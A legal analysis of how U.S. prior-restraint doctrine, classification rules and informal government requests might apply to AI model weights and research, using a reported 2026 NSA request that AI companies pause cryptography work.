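# Secrecy Orders, Classification and Prior Restraint Applied to AI Models and Research in the United States

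## What the government might want to suppress and where the law starts

To keep information secret, the United States government can classify its own documents, put a secrecy order on a patent application, treat facts about nuclear weapons as secret no matter who discovers them, and ask a judge to forbid a publication. Congress and the courts developed these powers with wars, military inventions and the atomic bomb in mind. It is unclear whether any of them applies to a private company or researcher who wants to release a dangerous AI model or publish a dangerous result.

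The question became practical in 2026. In June, a government order led Anthropic, one of the largest American AI developers, to switch off its two most advanced models. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had asked AI companies to pause research that might break common encryption, after the companies' progress alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking agency. Neither episode settled what the government could do to a company that refused.

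### Weights, findings, methods and answers

Suppose an AI model finds a much faster way to break a widely used cipher. The government might then want to suppress any of four things. Different people hold them, and some are harder to take back than others.

Model weights are the learned numbers that, together with a short program, make a trained AI model run. A very large model can have trillions of them. The developer normally keeps the weights on its own or rented servers, where it can delete them or restrict who uses them. An open-weight release means publishing the weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. The developer can later remove the files from its website, but it can't delete the copies on other people's machines, so a government order issued even a day after release achieves very little. An earlier order can also fail, because weights and research can be stolen.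 VandeHei reports that one fear among intelligence officials is that China could steal the companies' code-breaking work, which the companies themselves guard.

A finding is a research result in words, mathematics or source code, as distinct from the model that produced it. Here it would describe the attack on the cipher, perhaps in a few pages. The researchers know it, and so does every colleague or reviewer they have told. Publishing a finding is even harder to undo than publishing weights, because a reader who has understood the idea no longer needs the file. Two groups can also reach similar results independently. In a joint statement that VandeHei describes, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their researchers had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption protecting the internet. An order against one company would have left the other free to publish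 its own work.

Training code is more like research findings than like model weights. In *Governing AI R&D*, a legal analysis of ways to restrict dangerous AI, Mark and Scher (2025) point out that engineers write, discuss and refine training algorithms, mostly in a readable programming language, whereas nobody discusses weights number by number.

A patentable method is a process new and useful enough for its inventor to claim a patent on it, such as a cheaper way of training a model. The inventor files a full written description with the Patent and Trademark Office, which keeps most applications confidential for 18 months and then publishes them. Until publication, the method may be known only to the applicant and the office, and the government can still stop its disclosure. If a company keeps its method as a trade secret, or a researcher posts it online instead of filing, the office has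 no application to withhold.

The remaining object is a model's answers to users, meaning the text, code or other output it sends them from a company's servers. The users never get the weights, so the company can cut off future answers quickly, although it cannot retrieve those that users have already saved. Anthropic cut off access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, this way in June. It had received an export-control directive to suspend access to them for all foreign nationals, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). It disabled them for everyone, including Americans, presumably because a company cannot easily check each user's nationality. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the government cited national security. In *Legal Considerations Related to the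 Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, discussed the controls as unprecedented. A similar order would do much less against an open-weight model, because no single company runs all the copies.

These objects overlap, which makes it harder to suppress just one of them. If a researcher withholds the paper on the cipher but the model stays on sale, a user may be able to get the same attack by asking the model for it. If the company blocks those answers and later publishes the weights, anyone with the skill to retrain the model can try to remove the block.

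### Restraint before publication and punishment after it

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech and of the press. A prior restraint is a government order or licensing rule that forbids speech before it takes place. Courts accept prior restraints far less readily than subsequent punishment, which is a penalty imposed after the speech.

*Near v. Minnesota*, a 1931 Supreme Court decision that Open Casebook's *Prior Restraints* reprints in edited form, shows the difference between prior restraint and subsequent punishment. A Minneapolis newspaper, The Saturday Press, had accused the police chief of illicit relations with gangsters and the mayor of inefficiency. Under a state law against "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" periodicals, a Minnesota court permanently barred the publishers from putting out any paper of that kind. The Supreme Court struck down this order as a prior restraint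 but left officials free to use the libel laws against what the paper had already printed, which would have been subsequent punishment.

The Court objected in part because the Minnesota law required a publisher to satisfy a judge that his charges were true and that he had printed them with good motives, or else stop publishing. The Court reasoned that if a legislature could require that, it could also require the same proof before publication. Another difficulty is that the public cannot judge the wisdom of suppressing something it has never seen.

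Chief Justice Hughes allowed for exceptions, writing that no one would question that a government at war might prevent publication of the sailing dates of troop transports or the number and location of troops. Much of the dispute over AI is about how far this exception extends. A government lawyer can argue that publishing a working attack on a cipher is like publishing a sailing date, because the damage is immediate and no later trial can repair it. A researcher can answer that a sailing date is a fact about the government's own operations, while a weakness in a cipher is a mathematical fact that the cipher's users need to know so they can replace it.

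Later cases kept the exception narrow. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart asked whether disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. Mark and Scher expect that the government would have to meet this standard to enforce classification of private AI research. They doubt that speculative risks, even existential ones, would be enough, although they support restrictions on dangerous AI. Judges have occasionally blocked publication, most famously in *United States v. Progressive* (1979), which concerned a magazine article on the hydrogen bomb.

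Licensing is also a prior restraint, but courts treat it as a milder one. They can uphold a rule that requires speakers to get permission first if it has procedural safeguards, meaning short deadlines and prompt court review. Mark and Scher add that the licensing body needs clear standards and must bear the burden of justifying a refusal. They think requiring approval before a model is released is far easier to defend than banning the publication of research.

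Punishing a disclosure after the fact also has drawbacks for the government. The Espionage Act makes it a crime to disclose certain defense secrets, but a trial may force prosecutors to confirm the secret or reveal more of it. Mark and Scher find that officials often deal with leaks administratively for this reason. Prosecuting a developer for releasing model weights can deter other developers, but it doesn't remove the copies that thousands of people have already downloaded.

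### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

Courts also consider whether a law singles out speech for its subject or message. If it does, they usually apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. If the law is aimed at something other than content, they apply intermediate scrutiny, under which it must serve an important interest and burden speech no more than necessary.

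Mark and Scher illustrate this with public service announcements. A state law that banned images of cannabis from such announcements would face strict scrutiny because it restricts speech about a particular topic. A law that kept all televised announcements off local public stations after 10 p.m. would face intermediate scrutiny because it restricts the timing of broadcasts regardless of their content and leaves people other ways to communicate.

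By the same reasoning, a law against publishing papers on how to break encryption would face strict scrutiny. There is a good argument for applying the easier test to a law requiring developers to keep the weights of their largest models on secure servers. Mandatory safety testing before release is harder to categorize. Its purpose may be to stop dangerous conduct, but testers usually examine the text a model produces, and Mark and Scher concede that a court might therefore treat a testing requirement as a restriction on content.

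The government can sometimes win even under a demanding test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on "material support" for foreign terrorist organizations, even as applied to a group that wanted to teach two of them peaceful ways to resolve conflicts. The government did not have to prove that either organization was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher infer that preventing a future harm, such as AI-assisted biological weapons, could also count as a compelling interest. That inference is reasonable, but *Holder* offers less support for restricting a paper or a set of weights released to the whole world, because the case concerned help given directly to named organizations and the Court left people free to speak independently on the same subjects.

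All of this assumes that the material is speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether model weights are speech. If they are not, the government would not have to meet either test.

### Where an order to a company gets its authority

Even an order that does not restrict speech needs legal authority. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Court held the seizure unlawful because a president's power to issue such an order "must stem either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution itself," and neither authorized this one. Lawyers still use the framework Justice Jackson added in the case, under which a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress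 is silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's will.

A president's authority to order a stop to AI research would probably be uncertain at first, and a company could try to show that it was at its weakest. Congress has already legislated on secret inventions and nuclear information, with conditions attached, and the company could argue that a president who ignores those conditions is defying Congress. Justice Jackson reasoned in much the same way in the steel seizure case, where the seizure was inconsistent with three existing statutory policies.

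It has also become riskier for the government to claim new powers under old statutes. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president "regulate" imports during a declared emergency, does not authorize tariffs. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), three of the six justices behind the result relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for executive action of extraordinary economic or political significance. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. If the government tried to halt research inside the United States under the same act, it would face both arguments. A ban on sending a model abroad would be easier to defend because the act expressly mentions prohibiting exports.

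No federal statute makes research secret just because it is about AI, and none sets up a general system for approving models before release. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law to create one. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing. Compulsory evaluation before release existed only in proposed bills when the Congressional Research Service published *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in July 2026.

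In practice, it is harder to tell voluntary cooperation from compulsion. The White House finalized its testing framework in August and did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, and VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Companies may have good commercial reasons to cooperate, but their cooperation does not give the government legal power to compel a company that declines.

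The government therefore has to rely on cooperation or on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. The table below lists the main routes. Export licensing, the kind of law behind the June order, is under approval before release because an export license is permission given in advance.

| Route | What triggers it | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Request | An official asks; no statute is necessary | Anything the developer agrees to hold back |
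| Classification | An authorized official decides that disclosure would damage national security | Information that the government owns, produces or controls, including work under contract; ordinarily not independent private research |
| Secrecy order | A patent application whose publication a defense agency considers harmful to national security | The invention in the application; not a method that nobody tries to patent |
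| Restricted Data | The subject itself: nuclear weapons, nuclear material or nuclear energy | Findings on those subjects, possibly including private ones; arguably a model's answers or weights |
| Injunction | A lawsuit in which the government persuades a judge that publication would cause grave and immediate harm | A planned publication by the parties to the case |
| Approval before release | A law that requires a license; at present export rules, but no general law for releases inside the country | Under export rules, transfers to foreigners; under a new statute, potentially weights and public access to a model |

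## Asking a developer to hold research back

Officials who want a private developer to keep something secret usually begin by asking. A request can extend to things that legal orders cover poorly or not at all, such as research the company has not done yet. The company is free to refuse. If it agrees, it has no reason to sue, so it may never become clear whether the government could have forced it to comply.

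### The encryption episode of 2026

Most secure connections on the internet use RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which are safe only while certain mathematical problems remain hard to solve. A large quantum computer could solve them, so the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, has published replacements based on different mathematics. Organizations had been moving to this "post-quantum" cryptography slowly, assuming they had years to do it.

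AI cast doubt on that assumption. Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered weaknesses in current encryption while testing unreleased models. The companies promptly told the government, according to a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. VandeHei reports that the companies spoke privately with the administration in the summer, and that Google, to a lesser extent, also told the NSA of unexpectedly fast progress. He writes that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

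The only evidence for what happened next is what unnamed people told reporters. In the fullest account, a Reuters report reprinted as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two people familiar with the matter said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research because the NSA asked them to. Google's work came to a near standstill in November, and one of the two said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October. The New York Times had already reported on December 3 that the NSA had prompted the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the Times, as cited in Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026), the agency also wanted the companies to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with it. VandeHei is less sure than Reuters that every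 company complied. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters' questions, and the wording of the request is not public.

The public part of the episode began on November 30, when Anthropic published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the leading post-quantum standards. One paper describes a theoretical attack. The companies say these papers are unrelated to the secret findings, and Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, also treats the two as separate discoveries. Anthropic had shared the lattice results privately earlier in November, as Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*. If Anthropic's research really was on hold from October, the pause did not stop it from publishing some work on cryptography.

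On December 2 the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House cyber office announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat." The NSA separately urged the owners of national security systems, which hold classified information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, backed the call the same day.

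None of them named the affected ciphers, so outsiders guessed. Soghoian (2026) collected the guesses in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that P-256, an elliptic curve used across much of the internet, was broken. Cryptographers often call a cipher broken once an attack beats its promised security, even if the attack is not yet practical. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-regarded cryptography library, inferred something similar from the list of algorithms in the NSA's guidance. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. On December 3, after assessing the research Anthropic had reported, NIST (2026) said it was confident in its post-quantum standards and told organizations to speed up their transition. Soghoian pointed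 out that this assurance seemed to cover the lattice papers but not the secret findings.

The companies tried to calm concerns in their December 5 statement, writing that the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics, did not affect the post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They said they had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when," had restricted access to the findings, and were adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping develop new attacks on widely used encryption. Both planned to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. The companies did not mention a request to pause.

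Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering three measures that would go further: government security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, a first look for the agency at any significant code-breaking finding, and limits on how far commercial users could use AI to find weaknesses in ciphers. The agency had shared the proposals with the companies. Reuters could not determine whether the government meant them as formal requirements, how it would impose them or which agency would enforce them.

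The companies have confirmed that they are withholding findings and limiting what their models will do for users. They have not commented on the pause, and that omission matters because stopping research is a much larger concession than delaying a paper.

### Support for the request and objections to it

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the clearest endorsement from inside the industry. On a podcast broadcast on December 6, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said encryption was a special case because the government's interest in it is so strong. He described how to conduct the work, and who sees the results and when, as "the kind of decision that the government correctly has decided they get to make." He did not say what law gave the government that power.

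Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and leads the administration's task force on AI. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a written statement in which Clayton called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security and to America's commercial leadership. The quoted passages support cooperation in general and do not mention a pause. Clayton also reminded the companies of their commitments in the White House Accord, a set of voluntary promises on AI safety that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed in September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Officials cannot use the accord to compel anyone, but they can present a refusal as a broken promise.

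At least some delay has a reasonable security case, because defenders need time to replace a weak cipher and attackers can start work as soon as they know where to look. Knodel, writing about the rumors of that week, argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. The fear of Chinese theft that VandeHei reports is a reason to go further and limit the research itself, so that there is no finding to steal.

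Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT mathematician who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts delay when people need time to fix deployed systems, and calls responsible disclosure essential in those cases, but she objects to slowing research. Her article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), also welcomes coordination with national security agencies. Cryptographers trust a cipher because many people have tried and failed to break it, and she doubts that anyone could contain mathematical discoveries within national borders or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, an interest the article discloses, though her argument is common among cryptographers.

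Her distinction is useful for judging the NSA's request. A delay in publishing has a natural end, when most users have moved to safer encryption. It is harder to say when a pause in research should end, because nobody knows what weaknesses remain to be found. The government could reply that the distinction matters less when AI does the research. If a company can repeat a discovery cheaply by running its model again, anyone who steals the model may be able to do the same.

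Anthropic and OpenAI cited Goldwasser in their joint statement and agreed that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. They added that other countries also have laboratories. Johnson read this as pushback against restricting cryptographic research by American AI companies. The pushback was mild, since the companies were withholding their findings at the time and, if Reuters is right, observing the pause.

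Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Whether a pause would keep the knowledge from others is a separate question from whether the government may ask for one. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

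Soghoian also objects to the NSA's role. The agency both protects American communications and breaks other people's codes, so it may gain from a weakness that everyone else would want repaired. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them, though he concedes that only people with access to classified information can say. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose security flaws, but he considers it biased toward secrecy and thinks it probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. Giving the NSA a first look at new findings would worsen this conflict of interest, because the agency could learn of a weakness before the people who maintain the affected software.

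He also describes how secrecy affects independent experts. As he understands it, the people who know the details have promised secrecy and risk losing access to information if they speak, so the public has to rely on the government and the companies to assess how serious the problem is. A clearance requirement would add to the difficulty because the AI companies employ many foreign researchers. One of Reuters' sources said some non-American cryptographers could even lose the right to see their own work.

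### How earlier requests ended

Scientists have agreed to hold back dangerous research before. In early 1939, soon after the discovery of nuclear fission, the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues not to publish measurements showing whether a chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and the attempt collapsed. The war made a second attempt easier. In 1940 Gregory Breit, an American physicist, arranged through the National Research Council for journals to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists. If a paper looked useful for a weapon, the committee asked its authors to postpone publication. Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, held back a 1940 paper on getting atomic energy from the common form of uranium, which was not published until 1946.

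The physicists' arrangement lasted until the government moved fission research into the Manhattan Project, where military secrecy rules applied. In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which made such information secret by law. The silence also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American fission papers had disappeared from the journals and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb.

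The NSA made a similar request of cryptographers in the early 1980s. Relations had been bad since the late 1970s, when university researchers began publishing serious work on encryption and the government put secrecy orders on two patent applications in 1978. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, wanted a way to see papers before they appeared. At his urging, the American Council on Education set up a group of academics and lawyers, which in 1981 recommended voluntary review before publication. An author would send a manuscript to the NSA, the agency could ask for changes, and a small advisory committee would consider disputes. The author could still publish against the committee's advice. George Davida, a computer scientist in the group, dissented because he thought the restraint unnecessary and harmful to research.

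Inman warned scientists in 1982 that Congress might impose stricter controls if they did not cooperate. Congress never did. Some authors sent in papers, but the practice gradually lost importance as the field grew. Even when a company agreed to hold research back, someone else could publish it. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper by its cryptographer Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected, but the activist John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it on the internet.

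The best-known modern case concerned bird flu. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 virus so it could spread through the air between ferrets, which respond to flu much as humans do. The National Institutes of Health helped pay for both projects. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that advises the government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the main conclusions but omit the details that would let others repeat the work. The board had no power to order this. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments.

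The request to censor the papers lasted about three months. Officials could not find a workable way to give the missing details only to the scientists and health agencies that needed them. In February a World Health Organization meeting favored full publication. The advisory board reviewed revised versions in March and reversed itself, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full that spring and summer. The Dutch government, unlike the American one, had insisted that Fouchier get an export license first, and he applied under protest. The pause in experiments, planned for 60 days, lasted until January 2013 while governments and researchers worked out conditions for continuing.

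These cases suggest that a request to hold research back works best when the people asked agree on the danger and few others can do the work. The physicists had a common enemy, and Congress eventually gave their secrecy legal force. The flu researchers' profession was divided and argued largely in public. The NSA had an easier task in 2026 than Inman did, because it needed only a few companies to agree rather than a whole academic field. It also asked for more than he did. The 1981 scheme applied to finished papers and gave authors a way to appeal. The 2026 pause has no publicly known limit on its scope or duration, and no publicly known route of appeal.

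### When a request becomes coercion

The government may try to persuade a developer to hold research back. Officials often have information that companies lack, and the First Amendment does not stop them from telling a publisher that a story could get someone killed. But they may not use threats to get silence that the Constitution would forbid them to order. Otherwise, they could avoid the strict limits on prior restraint by threatening a publisher instead of seeking an injunction.

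*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) set the precedent for judging informal government requests to withhold material. Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from unsuitable books. The commission sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it recommended prosecutions to the attorney general. A police officer would then visit to ask what the distributor had done. The state argued that the commission only gave advice, since it could not punish anyone itself. The Supreme Court looked at the practical effect, which was that a distributor had stopped selling the books because he reasonably feared prosecution. It treated the arrangement as a system of prior restraint without the procedural safeguards such a system needs.

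The Court reaffirmed this unanimously in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed the New York agency that regulates insurance. According to the NRA's complaint, she told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would be less interested in pursuing certain violations if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups. She also published letters encouraging insurers and banks to consider the risks of dealing with such groups. The Court held that these allegations, if true, described unlawful coercion. A plaintiff must plausibly allege conduct that, in context, could reasonably be understood as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech.

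When lower courts apply that standard, they often consider the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory power over the listener, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. The Supreme Court treated these factors as useful guides, not a checklist. A threat does not have to be explicit, and an offer to overlook violations can count as one. A plaintiff who proves coercion may still not receive damages. After *Vullo* returned to the appeals court, the court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not clearly forbidden her conduct at the time.

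Many people harmed by such pressure cannot bring a case. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about the pandemic and elections. The Court held, six to three, that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the personal stake a federal court requires before it will hear a case, so it never decided whether the officials had gone too far. To get an order against the officials, the plaintiffs had to show that the government was likely to cause them further harm and that a ruling would prevent it. But the platforms had their own reasons for removing posts and had begun doing so before many of the government's contacts. The Court also held that people could not sue merely because they wanted to read what others might have posted.

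### What pressure on a company can look like

A dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, shows how far officials may go when a company refuses them. The department wanted permission to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not agree to their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. In late February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could no longer do business with it. Congress wrote the supply-chain laws mainly to keep out suppliers through which an adversary might spy on or sabotage government systems.

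Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the department had relied on two different statutes. In *Anthropic v. Department of War*, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. She found that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for publicly criticizing its position, and had probably also exceeded its statutory powers. In the other case, the federal appeals court in Washington declined on April 8 to suspend the designation under the second statute while it considered Anthropic's challenge. It heard argument in May. Both rulings were provisional, and together they protected Anthropic from only one of the two designations.

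The lawsuit concerned the terms on which the government could use a product, not the suppression of research, and retaliation for past speech differs from a threat meant to prevent future speech. The case still bears on later requests because courts judge a request in context. A company that has seen the government try to cut off its own or a competitor's customers may take a polite request as a threat. However, Anthropic refused the government, sued and won at least temporary relief, which shows that large AI companies do not always give in when officials ask.

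### Whether the 2026 request was coercive

On the public evidence, the NSA's request looks more like persuasion than coercion. Every account describes the agency as asking, and none mentions a threat. Altman has said he thinks the decision belongs to the government. The companies also had their own reasons to keep quiet about a weakness in encryption that protects their systems and customers.

The government's power over the companies weighs toward finding coercion. The NSA has no general authority to license AI research, but it belongs to an administration that can refuse to buy a company's products and can impose export controls, as it did on Anthropic in June. VandeHei compares the NSA's hidden role in reviewing unreleased models to a secret regulatory regime. The case would begin to resemble *Vullo* if an official had hinted that pausing cryptography work would speed up the review of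 the company's next model. A court would want to see the messages and hear from the people in the meetings.

The government could also argue that pausing research is not the same as suppressing speech. Running a model for weeks in search of an attack on a cipher is arguably conduct, while publishing the attack is speech. The coercion claim is therefore stronger against pressure to withhold a finding than against pressure to stop looking for one. A challenger could answer that the government wanted the search to stop because of what the researchers might learn and tell others. *Vullo* supports that answer because the Court held that the NRA had a First Amendment claim even though the pressure fell on insurance business, which is not speech.

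Standing would be the larger obstacle for anyone except the companies. A company that paused against its will could point to its own lost work. A researcher at that company would have to show that the NSA, not the employer, caused the pause, and that the employer would restart the work if a judge ordered the agency to stop. An employer may normally tell its staff what to work on. An outside cryptographer who wants to read the findings would have a still weaker case after *Murthy*. The Reuters report would help such plaintiffs somewhat because it attributes the pauses directly to the NSA's request, but its sources are anonymous and it would not show that the request contained a threat.

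Under the proposed rules, a company could still decline if the NSA only recommended clearances and an early look at findings. If the government required them, companies would no longer need to prove that a request hid a threat, but officials would need a law that let them control research the government had neither paid for nor produced.

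## Classifying research the government did not fund

Classification is the government's ordinary way of keeping secrets, but the NSA normally can't classify an AI company's attack on a cipher, because the government usually doesn't own or control the results of research that a company pays for and runs on its own computers. However, the large AI companies increasingly work with the government, and a contract, a joint test or a secrecy agreement can bring part of their research under the classification rules.

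### The conditions for classifying information

President Obama set out the current rules in Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (Information Security Oversight Office, 2009). The government can classify information only if four conditions are met. An official with written authority to classify must make the decision. The information must concern a subject listed in the order. The official must reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage. The information must also be "owned by, produced by or for," or "under the control of" the government.

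An attack on a widely used cipher would easily meet the conditions on subject and damage. The listed subjects include cryptology, scientific matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities of systems and infrastructure. The damage might justify Top Secret, the highest of the three levels, for information whose disclosure could cause "exceptionally grave damage." The NSA could also easily find an official with the necessary authority. A company's executives have no such authority, because the contractor rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Classification* leave original classification decisions to government officials.

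The requirement of government ownership or control is therefore the main obstacle. The order's definition of "information" includes this requirement, so the order does not cover knowledge that the government did not produce and does not own or control.

The order also forbids officials to classify basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security." This rule would do little for someone who had broken a cipher the military uses, but it would help more with a paper on why large models learn faster from some kinds of data, where the military connection is speculative. Officials also may not classify information to restrain competition or prevent embarrassment, and they must set a date or event for declassification, usually no more than 25 years away.

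### Why private research normally falls outside

President Carter's 1978 classification order barred officials from classifying the product of non-government research unless it revealed classified information that its developer had already received, or the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. The House Committee on Government Operations quotes the provision in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The current order has no such provision. The government could argue that this omission leaves more room to classify private work, but it would still have to show ownership, production or control.

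The committee was investigating the NSA's efforts to influence academic cryptography. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the National Science Foundation, which pays for much university research, and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all cryptographic work. The foundation's staff had checked almost two years earlier and learned that no such directive covered research. One or both of the visitors then said they "would have to get a law passed." The committee found no law, policy or regulation behind the NSA's claims, and no evidence that private ideas in cryptography were secret from birth. Inman, then the NSA's director, also said in a 1979 speech that, to his knowledge, nothing limited the publication of non-government cryptologic research inside the United States.

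The government's best argument is probably that it controls the information, though Executive Order 13526 doesn't define control. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the government about their findings and consulted it on what to disclose, so the NSA might say that it now controls them. I think a court would want more than that. An earlier classification order, from 1995, defined control as the originating agency's authority to regulate access to the information, which an agency doesn't have if it can only advise a company.

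A NASA regulation supports the narrower reading. It covers companies that send NASA unsolicited or other private proposals containing sensitive information. As reproduced in LegalFix's *Proprietary information*, the rule applies when NASA declines to support a proposal that would deserve classification "if it were under Government jurisdiction." That wording implies that handing over a document does not by itself put its contents under government jurisdiction. According to the rest of the rule, reproduced at CustomsMobile, NASA should tell the company to protect the proposal as though it were classified, but only while another agency prepares an "advisory" opinion.

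The NSA can classify its own work on a company's finding, including any improvement its mathematicians make, but this doesn't make the company's original notes secret. Even a valid classification label doesn't stop outsiders from publishing. Mark and Scher point out that the Pentagon Papers were already classified when *The New York Times* obtained them, and the government still had to ask a court to stop the newspaper. The penalties in Executive Order 13526 apply to government employees, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees, but not to an independent researcher with no such connection.

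### How private research comes under the rules

The government most often gains the power to classify a company's research through a contract. If the government pays a company to look for weaknesses in ciphers, the results are "produced for" the government and officials may classify them. The standard security clause in federal contracts requires a contractor with access to classified information to follow the government's security rules, and an attached form specifies which parts of the work are secret. Defense contracts may also forbid the release of unclassified information about the project without approval.

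Executive Order 13526 requires contractors and grantees without authority to classify to protect any information they produce that they believe should be classified, even if nobody expected the work to produce it. They must send it to the appropriate agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. President Carter's classification order had a similar provision, but the office overseeing classification reported no action under it in almost two years.

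Researchers have long worried that government funding could bring secrecy. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA encryption, that it would not fund parts of his proposal, which the NSA wanted to fund instead. Adleman objected because he had not applied to the NSA and feared it might classify his work or cut off his funding if he refused. He said he would not accept the agency's money in the climate of the time, according to the House Committee on Government Operations.

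Selling the government a finished product is different from doing research for it. Defense One (2026) reported in August that the NSA was already using versions of Anthropic's Mythos model under special arrangements. The NSA may classify what it does with the model, but Anthropic built Mythos before those arrangements, and buying access to a product does not ordinarily give the customer ownership of the research behind it. Defense One (2026) had reported in June, citing an official, that NSA security testers lost access because their permission came through Anthropic's early-access program. An agency that can lose access this way would struggle to show that it controls the model.

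Classification is more complicated when the government and a company test a model together. Government staff might bring secret facts about a military network, while the company brings its model and engineers. The secret facts remain classified wherever they are recorded or shared, including in the company's notes. The company should settle in advance who owns the results, because the government may otherwise claim that the whole project produced information for it.

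Secrecy agreements bind individuals as well as companies. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised to get approval before publishing anything about the agency, but he published a book on the fall of Saigon without it. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court ruled that he had broken a promise made in a position of trust and let the government take his profits, although the government did not contend that the book contained classified information. The Court also left in place an order requiring him to submit future writings for review.

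AI researchers who receive clearances sign similar, though usually narrower, promises. The standard form forbids them to disclose classified information for as long as it remains classified. A further agreement, for especially sensitive intelligence, requires them to submit related material for review before publishing it. *Snepp* does not let the government censor everything a cleared researcher writes. In *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the CIA could not use its secrecy agreement to censor unclassified material or information from public sources.

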